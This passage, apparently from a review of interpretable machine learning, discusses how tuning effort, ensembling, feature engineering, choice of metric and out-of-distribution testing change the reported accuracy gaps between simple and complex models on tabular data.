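Some reported gaps in accuracy depend on how much effort researchers put into each method. An earlier study found that one additive model, IGANN, could outperform EBM. Billa and colleagues found that EBM was usually better, and they attribute the difference to the earlier study's settings, which didn't allow EBM any interactions. *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) cites a similar case among opaque models, in which neural networks sometimes outperformed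 boosted trees once both were tuned equally.

Erickson and colleagues tried up to 200 settings for most methods and then averaged the predictions of several tuned versions. Without the averaging, the top three models would all have ranked below the fourth. Averaging usually isn't an option for readable models, because an average of many rule lists, such as Letham and colleagues' rule lists for predicting stroke, isn't itself a rule list. Part of the gap in such rankings therefore comes from requiring a single model.

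Better variables can narrow the accuracy gap between simple and complex models. When Holte removed the best variable from the voting data, 1R lost 8.4 points and C4 lost 6.2, so the gap between them grew from 0.4 points to 2.6. A complex model can partly reconstruct a missing variable from the others, but for a simple model someone has to supply it, as the chess players did when they invented features for bad bishops. TabArena uses the variables as given, and Erickson and colleagues point out that further work on the variables could change the ranking. A hospital whose doctors can suggest good variables may lose less accuracy by using a simple model than the benchmark results imply.

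The same gap can look small or large depending on the measure. On the thyroid data, C4 was only 1.9 percentage points more accurate than 1R, but 1R made three times as many errors. The five-item scores of Jung and colleagues had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.92 for random forests. Improvability counts the distance from a perfect 1 as error, so by that measure the forests had 38% less error, almost the same as the figure for linear models in TabArena. TabArena's main ranking uses Elo ratings, which count how often one method beats another and ignore the margin. The best linear version has a rating of 435, and a random forest with default settings is fixed at 1,000, so we would expect the linear model to win on about one data set in 27.

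Nearly all these comparisons also draw the test cases at random from the same data as the training cases. Billa and colleagues ran a second test on the regression problems, in which they trained each model without one quarter of the range of outcomes and tested it on that quarter. EBM and the short formulas stayed near the top, and the lasso tended to rank higher than in the ordinary test, while decision trees and the lasso with products and powers fell in the ranking. A hospital whose future patients differ from its past ones may therefore lose less accuracy by using a plain linear model than a random split of its records would suggest.
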